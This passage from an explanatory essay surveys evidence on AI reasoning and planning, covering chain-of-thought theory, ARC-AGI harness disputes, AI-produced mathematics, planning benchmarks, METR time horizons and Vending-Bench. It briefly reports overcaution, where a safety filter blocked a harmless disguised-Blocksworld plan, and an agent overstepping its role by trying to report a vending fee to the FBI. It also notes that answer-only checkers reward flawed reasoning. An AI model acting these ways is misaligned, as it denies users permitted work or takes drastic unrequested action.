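A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so a model that answers immediately can do only a fixed number of sequential calculations, however hard the question is. If it first writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, it can use each step to work out the next.

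Suppose five cups of different colours stand in a row, and a model has to work out their final order from a list of a thousand shuffles. Each step is easy if the model writes down the new order after every shuffle, but a model that answers at once has to combine all thousand shuffles within its layers.

Computer scientists describe this limit with a class of problems called TC0. A problem is in TC0 if circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve it for inputs of any length, using a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of that length. The gates can take majority votes as well as apply "and", "or" and "not". Essentially all known results limit transformers without a chain of thought to problems in TC0, according to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). Most researchers believe the cup problem is outside TC0, though nobody has proved this. *Chain of Thought Empowers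 Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer can solve it if it writes out a number of steps proportional to the length of the list.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows what transformers can compute with different numbers of intermediate steps. In the table, n is the input length.

| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
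|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0, on the known results |
| About log n | Probably still not whether a network of one-way streets leads from one point to another |
| About n | The cup problem, but nothing that takes an ordinary computer much more than n² steps |
| A fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P, the class that computers can solve in a number of steps that is a power of n |
| Unlimited | Anything that a computer can solve |

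The number of written steps therefore works much like computing time. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) gives the relation as

TIME(r) ⊆ CoT(r) ⊆ TIME(r² + n²),

if we ignore logarithmic factors in the last term. TIME(t) is the set of yes-or-no problems that a simple theoretical computer can solve in about t steps, and CoT(r) is the set that some transformer can solve with about r written tokens. The upper limit contains r² because each new token can draw on all the earlier ones.

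These theorems are about inputs that grow without limit, so they don't prove that a particular model will fail at a thousand shuffles. A network could combine the shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in ten rounds because 2^10 is more than a thousand. A large model has enough layers for that. The theorems also show only that suitable weights exist, and gradient descent may not find them. Writing out the steps can also be impractical. If an input of n tokens needs n² steps, an input of 1,000 tokens would require writing a million tokens.

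Even so, the results answer one objection to step 5 by showing that a network of fixed depth can carry out a long argument in which each step depends on the last, provided it writes the argument down.

### Learning from checked answers

Reinforcement learning teaches a model to write useful steps. Developers give it a problem with a known answer and have it write, say, 16 attempts. A program scores each attempt 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If two are right, the average score is 2/16, or 0.125. In one common method, gradient descent makes each attempt more or less likely in proportion to its score minus the average, which is +0.875 for each right attempt and −0.125 for each wrong one.

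If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, the scores don't differ and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore need problems that the model can solve some of the time. Nobody has to write out the correct reasoning, but a program that checks only the answer also rewards bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* describes how quickly models improved at mathematics. Five years ago, an OpenAI model got 55% on a test of school arithmetic, while a group of children aged 9 to 12 got 60%. In 2023 the same test was easy for the company's top model, which also scored 700 out of 800 on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam.

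### The charge of pattern matching

Critics suspected that models did well on such tests by matching each problem to similar ones in their training data. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) tested this by turning the same kind of school problems into templates and changing the names and numbers. Scores varied between versions and tended to fall when the numbers changed, though the problems still required the same reasoning.

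Adding an irrelevant remark to a problem lowered accuracy much more, by up to 65%. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

The result shows that those models relied partly on how school problems usually look, since such problems rarely contain an irrelevant number. The models may still have been able to reason to some extent, because children make similar mistakes. In a well-known French study, many pupils who were told that a ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats added the two numbers to work out the captain's age.

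In 2023, Dziri and colleagues tested language models on problems made of many small steps. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time. GPT-3, after being trained on multiplication, was almost perfect on problems of the sizes in its training data but failed on larger ones. The researchers concluded that models match pieces of a calculation to pieces in their training data, without learning the general procedure.

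They also argued that small errors must add up. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects itself, it gets all n steps right with probability p^n. At 99% per step, it finishes 100 steps correctly only 37% of the time, compared with 90% of the time at 99.9% per step. But better training can reduce this weakness, because p isn't fixed and a model that checks its work can recover from a mistake. Some puzzles that require long sequences of moves also test planning.

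Both experiments used models that are several generations old. Arithmetic has also become a poor test, because developers can generate unlimited practice problems. Puzzles designed to be unfamiliar are better evidence about current systems.

### ARC-AGI

In 2019 François Chollet proposed defining intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given its built-in knowledge and experience. By this definition, a program that needs millions of games to learn to play chess well is skilled but not very intelligent.

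His ARC-AGI tests are meant to measure this. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by filling in every enclosed shape. The test-taker has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles rely only on basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry.

People don't find all the ARC puzzles easy. In the H-ARC study, they averaged 64% on one set of 400 puzzles from version 1. For version 2, the designers kept only evaluation puzzles that at least two people had solved, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). So claims that humans can solve 100% of a version mean that somebody solved each puzzle, and an average person would score less.

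Version 3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small turn-based games. A player gets no instructions and has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the earlier versions had become easier to prepare for as developers added training data aimed at them.

The score for version 3 depends on how many actions a player needs. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for one level as

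(human actions / AI actions)²,

with a maximum of 1. If the human baseline is 10 actions and the AI takes 20, it scores 25%. Thinking before an action costs nothing. The table shows how quickly scores have risen. The version 3 column uses ARC Prize's Standard harness, the one that treats every developer's models alike.

| Model | Date of result | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
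| o3, medium effort (OpenAI) | May 2025 | 53.0% | 3.0% | |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | May 2026 | | | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | July 2026 | over 90% | over 90% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | July 2026 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | | | 62.7% |

The failures of early 2026 supported the charge that the models were pattern matching. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the tests, reviewed 160 recorded games by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that in one game, Opus noticed that one control rotated a container and another poured paint, but didn't combine them to reproduce a target picture. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about combinations of keys for Breakout, an old arcade game with a paddle and a ball, and played accordingly.

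The rise since then could partly reflect practice on similar games. Claude Opus 5 was the first Anthropic model developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, its gain over its predecessor was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one ordinary puzzle before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor when a game combined rules in an unusual way. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on similar games, though his test can't show whether Anthropic did that.

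### Two scores for one model

GPT-6 Astra scored very differently on version 3 with two different harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best result of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, on the same hidden games.

The difference is mainly in what the model can remember. In July, OpenAI criticized the official harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) for discarding a model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. When the record grew too long, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of deletions. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens.

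Chollet largely accepted the complaint. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he thinks a harness should not be allowed if someone built it for the benchmark or put knowledge of the puzzles into it, but that general settings any customer can use are fair. An earlier experiment shows the reason for this distinction, as Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which researchers had built a harness by hand, but zero on an unfamiliar one.

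The Provider Adapter applies OpenAI's two general settings to Astra.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

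Memory made more difference than reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no extra reasoning in the Provider Adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. TNW also corrected a comparison it had helped to spread, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because those scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, the score rose from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement for two months.

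ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by arguing that it contains all the information needed to win, and that a future AGI should be able to decide for itself what to write down. That makes 62.7% the right score for comparing Astra with other companies' models. But 99.9% is fairer for comparing Astra with people, because the human players kept their memories between moves and the adapter doesn't contain any hints about the games.

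ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of actions used by those who finished each level. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that people would still learn from fewer actions than AI systems, even after the systems could finish the games.

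Even the lower score may be better than an average person's. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games. The Decoder reported in March that the scoring baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, a much tougher standard than the median, which helps explain why the human average is so low.

Astra is expensive, though. Version 3 has 135 games, 25 of them public, so the hidden set has at most 110. The 99.9% run therefore cost at least $170 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid people about $18 for each game they attempted and completed.

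The result is also incomplete by Chollet's definition, because the score includes the experience Astra gained within each game but not the enormous amount of training before that. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite goals.

### Research mathematics

Mathematicians wrote Tier 4, the hardest set of problems in FrontierMath, to resemble research but have answers that a program can check. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model solves 98%, and Epoch has since declared the tier saturated.

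The two scores are on slightly different sets of problems, because in June 2026 Epoch revised the benchmark to fix errors that had affected 42% of FrontierMath problems. The old scores may have been too low, since even a model that reasoned perfectly could have lost marks on the faulty problems. But if every faulty problem had been impossible, a perfect model could still have scored over half, so the corrections can't account for most of the rise from 5%.

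Open problems are a better test of reasoning because there is no known answer to recall, but they are much harder to mark. In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on the ten problems of First Proof, a challenge set by leading mathematicians. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that such proofs are hard to check without expert review. Scientific American reported that several AI solutions to the problems looked credible at first, but experts soon questioned them.

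Within months the results were much stronger. In May OpenAI announced that a model had disproved the unit-distance conjecture, an open problem of Erdős's about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* claimed to solve or make substantial progress on ten long-standing problems. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Those two results were therefore less original than OpenAI had suggested, but their last steps were still new, and human mathematicians also build on other people's ideas.

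The best-known result concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Whether a smooth flow always stays smooth is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a proof that it does not. A fluid that starts at rest and is acted on by a smooth force can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down, in a finite time. According to Quanta Magazine, 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* says the solution took about 88 hours to find.

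The agents also wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language in which software can check that every step follows from the ones before. Lean can't check whether the paper describes the same proof, and in October a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that it doesn't. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The discrepancy matters more for understanding the proof than for judging whether a machine can find one.

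The machine's share of the work is also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, allege that OpenAI gained access to their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. If the allegation is true, the result is weaker evidence of independent reasoning, though completing the proof would still have been a considerable feat.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results, all by an unreleased model. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If each group corresponds to one problem, the model produced results that OpenAI considered worth publishing on about 9% of the problems. Even a much lower rate would be remarkable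 for open research problems.

Mathematicians have confirmed far less. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* reports that OpenAI withdrew the three papers because of one sign error. OpenAI revised another 14. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative said that OpenAI had released about half of the results without full verification. Three withdrawals out of 722 may understate the error rate, because OpenAI found those errors itself and outside experts will need months or years to read the rest.

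On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results. It published its proof of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns the space needed to turn a needle, and its disproof of a standard assumption about how fast algorithms can be. The third result is a 1,147-page argument about Yang–Mills theory, the subject of another Millennium Prize Problem. OpenAI has withheld it while five physicists decide what to do with it, so outsiders can't yet give the claim much weight.

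The conclusion holds even if only some of the October papers are right. If a system proves even a few dozen theorems that specialists had tried and failed to prove, it has done something that very few people can do and that recall can't explain.

### An uneven profile

Strong reasoning in one area has not reliably predicted strong reasoning in another. Around 2023, models that could pass university entrance exams often miscounted the letter r in "strawberry", partly because they read tokens instead of letters. In July 2026, Alberto asked in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* how a model that worked on Erdős problems could fail at more than nine out of ten simple games. The question was slightly unfair because the model's 7.8% score included penalties for slow play as well as failure, and the test harness discarded the model's reasoning.

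Gaps like this can also close quickly. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reported that language models scored over 90% in many subjects on a broad knowledge test but below 20% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. It took this as a sign that broad knowledge and reasoning about new problems are separate abilities. By July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2. The two abilities may well be separate, but current methods have improved both.

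A more lasting pattern is that models do best where a program can check the answer. The October manuscripts show this within a single task, because software can confirm a proof but not that a paper is clear. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems in the release and tried to read the solution. The colleague said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it straight in the bin.

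Much everyday reasoning is harder to check than mathematics or puzzle games. A doctor deciding whether a patient needs another scan may never learn whether the choice was right, and two good judges can disagree about which witness to believe. Developers can't generate millions of such cases and grade them reliably, so success in mathematics and puzzle games is weak evidence about how well networks will handle them. That success is still good evidence that networks trained by gradient descent can reason from premises to conclusions nobody had reached before, which critics who see deep learning as pattern matching had doubted. Some of those critics want to add symbolic components to the networks, but the argument that mathematics requires them is now much weaker.

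## Human-level planning

Planning means working out a series of actions that leads from the present situation to a goal. It includes both solving a puzzle with fully known rules and carrying out a long project while circumstances change. Someone opening a café may have to deal with late builders or a rent increase, and can't list every such event in advance. Researchers have mostly tested planning with puzzles, because a program can check the answers.

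### A planning problem in formal terms

A formal planning problem specifies which facts are true at the start, which actions are possible and which facts must be true at the end. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before anyone can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. If s is the set of facts that are true now, an action a is possible when s contains all of its preconditions. Taking it produces the new set

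s′ = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a),

where del(a) contains the facts that the action makes false and add(a) the facts that it makes true. A plan is valid if every action is possible when its turn comes and the goal is true at the end.

The best-known test problem is Blocksworld, in which a robot hand moves one block at a time. To pick up a block from the table, the hand must be empty and the block must have nothing on top of it. Suppose block C is on top of block A, block B stands beside them, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

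| Step | Action | Blocks afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lift C off A | A and B on the table, C in the hand |
| 2 | Put C on the table | A, B and C on the table |
| 3 | Pick up B | A and C on the table, B in the hand |
| 4 | Put B on C | A on the table, B on C |
| 5 | Pick up A | B on C, A in the hand |
| 6 | Put A on B | A on B, B on C |

The order matters because if the hand put A on B straight after step 2, it would have to take them apart again to get B onto C. Three blocks can stand in only 13 arrangements, but ten can stand in about 59 million, so trying every arrangement soon becomes impractical. A simple method that always works is to put every block on the table and then build the towers from the bottom up. It needs at most four actions per block, though a shorter plan often exists.

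### PlanBench and the disguised blocks

*PlanBench* (2022), a set of planning tests from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, found that even GPT-4 did badly on most kinds of Blocksworld question. The problems were small, with at most five blocks and 16 steps. When the group gave 50 people one such problem each, 39 produced a valid plan.

The group also made a disguised version called Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the rules but changes the words. In an example from *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), a model is told that it can "attack" an object if "province", "planet" and "harmony" are true, and that attacking causes "pain". This is the ordinary rule for picking up a block. A program that searches for plans does equally well on both versions, because its method does not depend on what the words mean. Language models before late 2024 solved only a few percent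 of the disguised problems, which suggests that they relied heavily on training text about stacking blocks.

OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did much better. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that it solved 97.8% of 600 ordinary problems, 52.8% of the disguised ones and 37.3% when random strings replaced the misleading words. But its score fell quickly on a harder set of 110 ordinary problems, and the length of its reasoning didn't correspond to how much search a problem required. It had learned something more general than its predecessors had, but was still far from a dependable planner.

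The disguised test, too, measures more than planning. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro returned no plan for one of the disguised problems because its safety filter blocked the response. People would probably also find it harder to plan with actions called "feast" and "succumb" than with blocks.

### Language models against classical planners

Classical planners are programs that search systematically through possible states. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compared these planners with language models on 360 new problems, 45 from each of eight families. Besides Blocksworld, the families included running a lift, pushing boxes around a warehouse and making sandwiches for children with allergies. The largest Blocksworld problem had 477 blocks.

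Each language model got one attempt per problem and no tools. The three classical planners had 30 minutes per problem. They were LAMA, the usual standard of comparison, and two winners from the most recent international planning competition. In a second round, the researchers replaced all the names with random strings.

| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
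| Scorpion Maidu (competition winner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (competition winner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

The best language model therefore solved slightly more problems than the best planner, and almost as many with random names. Memory might explain part of this. In its written reasoning, Gemini often recognised four of the families, including Blocksworld, from their structure alone, and it never recognised the other four. But recognition doesn't seem to have made much difference, since Gemini solved seven fewer problems in each group when the names changed, falling from 104 to 97 in the families it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the rest.

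The results vary a lot between problem families. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems about collecting spanners but only 16 of 45 about coordinating planetary rovers, where LAMA solved 34. The planners ran on a single processor core and often finished in seconds, while the language models needed large clusters of chips. The test accepted any valid plan. Finding the shortest plan is much harder, and Corrêa and colleagues think classical planners still have a decisive advantage at that task.

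Kambhampati argued in 2024 that language models can't plan by themselves but can help a larger system plan. In his proposal, a model suggests a plan, a separate program checks it and reports any mistakes, and the model tries again until the plan passes. The newer results are strong evidence against his first claim, since nothing corrected Gemini's plans before it submitted them. His second claim holds up better because Gemini failed to give a valid plan for 115 of the 360 problems, so anyone relying on its plans would still want a program to check them.

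Checkers probably also contributed to GPT-5's improvement. Corrêa and colleagues attribute the improvement to training for problems that require reasoning, and developers do much of that training on tasks whose answers software can check. So a model may need less outside checking when it runs because its answers were checked more during training. But nobody can write a checker for a project like opening a café, because it would need an exact list of what every action does.

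### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle at increasing sizes. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs, this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. The models did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy collapsed to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the procedure for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped.

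Critics, including Alex Lawsen, objected that some of the puzzles couldn't be answered within the models' limit of 64,000 tokens. A tower of 15 discs takes 32,767 moves, which would need more than 300,000 tokens at ten tokens per move. The objection is right about the largest towers, but accuracy had already collapsed by around ten discs. A ten-disc tower takes only 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens, so the limit probably doesn't explain the collapse unless the models used most of their tokens on reasoning first.

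Another objection concerned a puzzle in which pairs of people cross a river, with rules about who may be left with whom. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution, so the researchers were clearly wrong to count the models' answers as failures. But the models also failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves to solve. The same models could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, perhaps because its solution is widely available online.

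Lawsen also asked models to write a program that solves the 15-disc tower, and they did. So they had learned the procedure even though they couldn't write out its thousands of moves. Most people would do no better by hand and would also rather write the program.

Results from later models weakened the original conclusion more than any of these objections did. GPT-5 wrote a valid 1,729-step plan for one of the lift problems, so the collapse of early 2025 wasn't a fixed limit of such models. Token limits still make some newer tests hard to compare. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) allows 2,048 tokens per answer, while Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used all 65,536 of its reasoning tokens on a single problem with random names.

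### Whether errors must accumulate

Yann LeCun has argued that long answers from language models are bound to go wrong. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course for good. An answer of n tokens then stays on course with probability

(1 − e)^n,

which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. Dziri's argument about multiplication has the same form, but LeCun applied it to every token that a model writes.

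| Length of answer | e = 1 in 1,000 | e = 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 37% | 99% |
| 10,000 tokens | 0.005% | 90% |
| 100,000 tokens | practically zero | 37% |

The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption that mistakes are permanent is doubtful. If a model catches and repairs a share c of its mistakes, the probability of staying on course becomes

(1 − e(1 − c))^n.

If a model makes one mistake per 1,000 tokens and repairs 99% of its mistakes, its lasting error rate is one in 100,000. This moves it from the table's middle column to the right-hand one and raises its chance of finishing 10,000 tokens correctly from almost nothing to 90%. Success still falls exponentially with length, so LeCun would be right about very long tasks if e and c never improved, but developers can improve both.

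GPT-5's longest correct plan on the ordinary problems had 1,729 steps, which gives a rough idea of how low its error rate can be. If each step had a 1% chance of a lasting mistake, the chance of a valid plan would be about three in 100 million. At 0.1%, it would be about 18%. Luck may have helped, since this was the longest of 205 correct plans, but not enough to make a 1% error rate plausible.

Correction works best while a model is still thinking, because it can discard a bad idea, whereas an action may be harder to undo. In the box-pushing puzzle, the player can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there. A system that pays the wrong supplier may not get the money back. The system also has to notice its mistake, which is much harder when a poor strategy takes months to show its effects than when a program crashes. LeCun concludes that machines need a different design, but his formula alone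 doesn't establish that.

### How METR measures long tasks

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how well AI systems handle longer work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Most of the tasks involve software. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus describes a long one, which is to write code that matches payments across currencies and time zones without processing any twice. Experts took an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes to do it.

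The researchers first timed people with relevant expertise. A review on the blog emptysqua.re explains that they paid extra for speed or success, and that people failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful people's times. Models then attempted the same tasks with no time limit. For each model, METR fits a curve of the form

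P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives 50% whatever the value of b.

How long a task takes a human predicted well whether a model could do it. METR's research summary *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggests this is because agents often seemed to have the skills for single steps but struggled to string many of them together. That makes the time horizon a reasonable measure of planning, although a long task may also be hard for other reasons.

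Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these values.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

Since 2024, horizons have grown faster than the original study's rate of one doubling every seven months. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

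The same revision shows how much a single model's measured horizon depends on the choice of tasks. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although none of the models had changed. Even so, errors of this size can't explain why the horizon has grown more than a thousandfold since GPT-3.5.

### Beyond 16 hours

To locate a model's 50% point, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones, so METR's 12-hour estimate for it had a range of 5 to 66 hours. In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 16 hours, the upper limit of what the tasks could measure. METR considers higher estimates from that set unreliable because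 they would depend on a handful of tasks.

On 20 November, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. If so, the trend has continued past the old limit. But the new values depend partly on METR's estimates of how long people would need for the longest tasks.

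### Half the time is not enough

Employers rarely want work that is right only half the time. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a graph of 50% success doesn't address reliability, which he considers the main problem with these systems. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are much shorter. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes for Opus 4.5, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 4 hours.

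The two Mythos figures fit METR's formula with b equal to 1. If the same curve held at higher success rates, Mythos would have a 95% horizon of about 50 minutes and a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes. Nobody has measured these horizons, and doing so would be hard because a few faulty tasks could keep even a perfect model below 99%. People also fail some of METR's tasks, and METR doesn't count those failed attempts when it estimates task lengths. So a 50% success rate is closer to human performance than it sounds, but it is still a poor basis for leaving a system unsupervised.

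The ratio between a model's 80% and 50% horizons also bears on LeCun's argument. If a model made lasting mistakes at a constant rate per hour of work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. Mythos's was a quarter, which is fairly close, but Opus 4.5's was less than a tenth. Opus 4.5 failed more short tasks than a constant rate would predict, given how many long ones it completed, so some of its failures must have depended more on the kind of task than on its length.

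METR's time horizon, which describes what a finished model can do, differs from Cotra's effective horizon length, which is how much experience a model needs in training to find out whether one attempt went well. The effective horizon length helps determine how much compute training takes. A model trained only on one-hour tasks might complete a week-long task by breaking it into parts. It would then have a long time horizon despite a short effective horizon. If time horizons kept growing while training tasks stayed short, this would support Cotra's lower estimates of training compute, but developers rarely disclose how long their training tasks are.

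### Real research work

METR's test tasks are easier than ordinary work in several ways, which METR acknowledges and Witkin lists in *Against the METR graph*. A program scores every task, no task involves other people or agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize a single mistake. But software companies do have many well-defined tasks, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that the graph gives almost no information about whether AI will replace skilled workers.

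Data from inside AI companies gives a better idea of the gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete real research tasks without help. The first two rows of the table give these estimates. The last two rows come from fitting METR's formula to them, using the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
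| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The implied horizons are rough, especially the 80% ones, which lie far below the range of the data. They suggest that agents became able to do much longer tasks some of the time, but that the length of task they could do reliably hardly increased. Researchers may have given the agents harder tasks as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress. Success also depended heavily on the type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35% at launching them.

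In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam also estimates an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes for Google. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap comes from how METR times its tasks. A skilled programmer new to a piece of software may need up to ten times as long as someone who works on it every day, and company estimates presumably reflect the people who know the work. Even a tenfold difference would leave the benchmark estimates three or four times longer than the company ones.

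Models do worst where success depends on judgment. In METR's November update, models designed new tests of AI systems, but METR's staff found none of the designs clearly useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Another METR trial had a clear measure of success but no set route to it. Volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and since 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR let six AI models try to improve on one of the latest records, with up to $10,000 per run. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, improved it by about 1% and 1.5%. People spend roughly $2,500 for each 1%, mostly on ideas that don't work. The agents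 were better value than people for small budgets, up to $3,300 at best, but fell behind as budgets grew because people kept finding new ideas, while many of the agents' ideas weren't very original.

### Agents that run a shop

Running a business requires planning around customers, suppliers and limited money. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built a simulation called Vending-Bench in which an agent starts with $500 and manages a vending machine. In early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with about $2,200 on average, more than the $844 of the one person who tried it. But every model failed in some runs, often after misunderstanding when a delivery would arrive. In one run, the agent tried to report the machine's $2 daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

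A later version simulates a full year. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 made about $8,000, the best result at the time. Avoiding collapse was no longer the main difficulty, but Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000.

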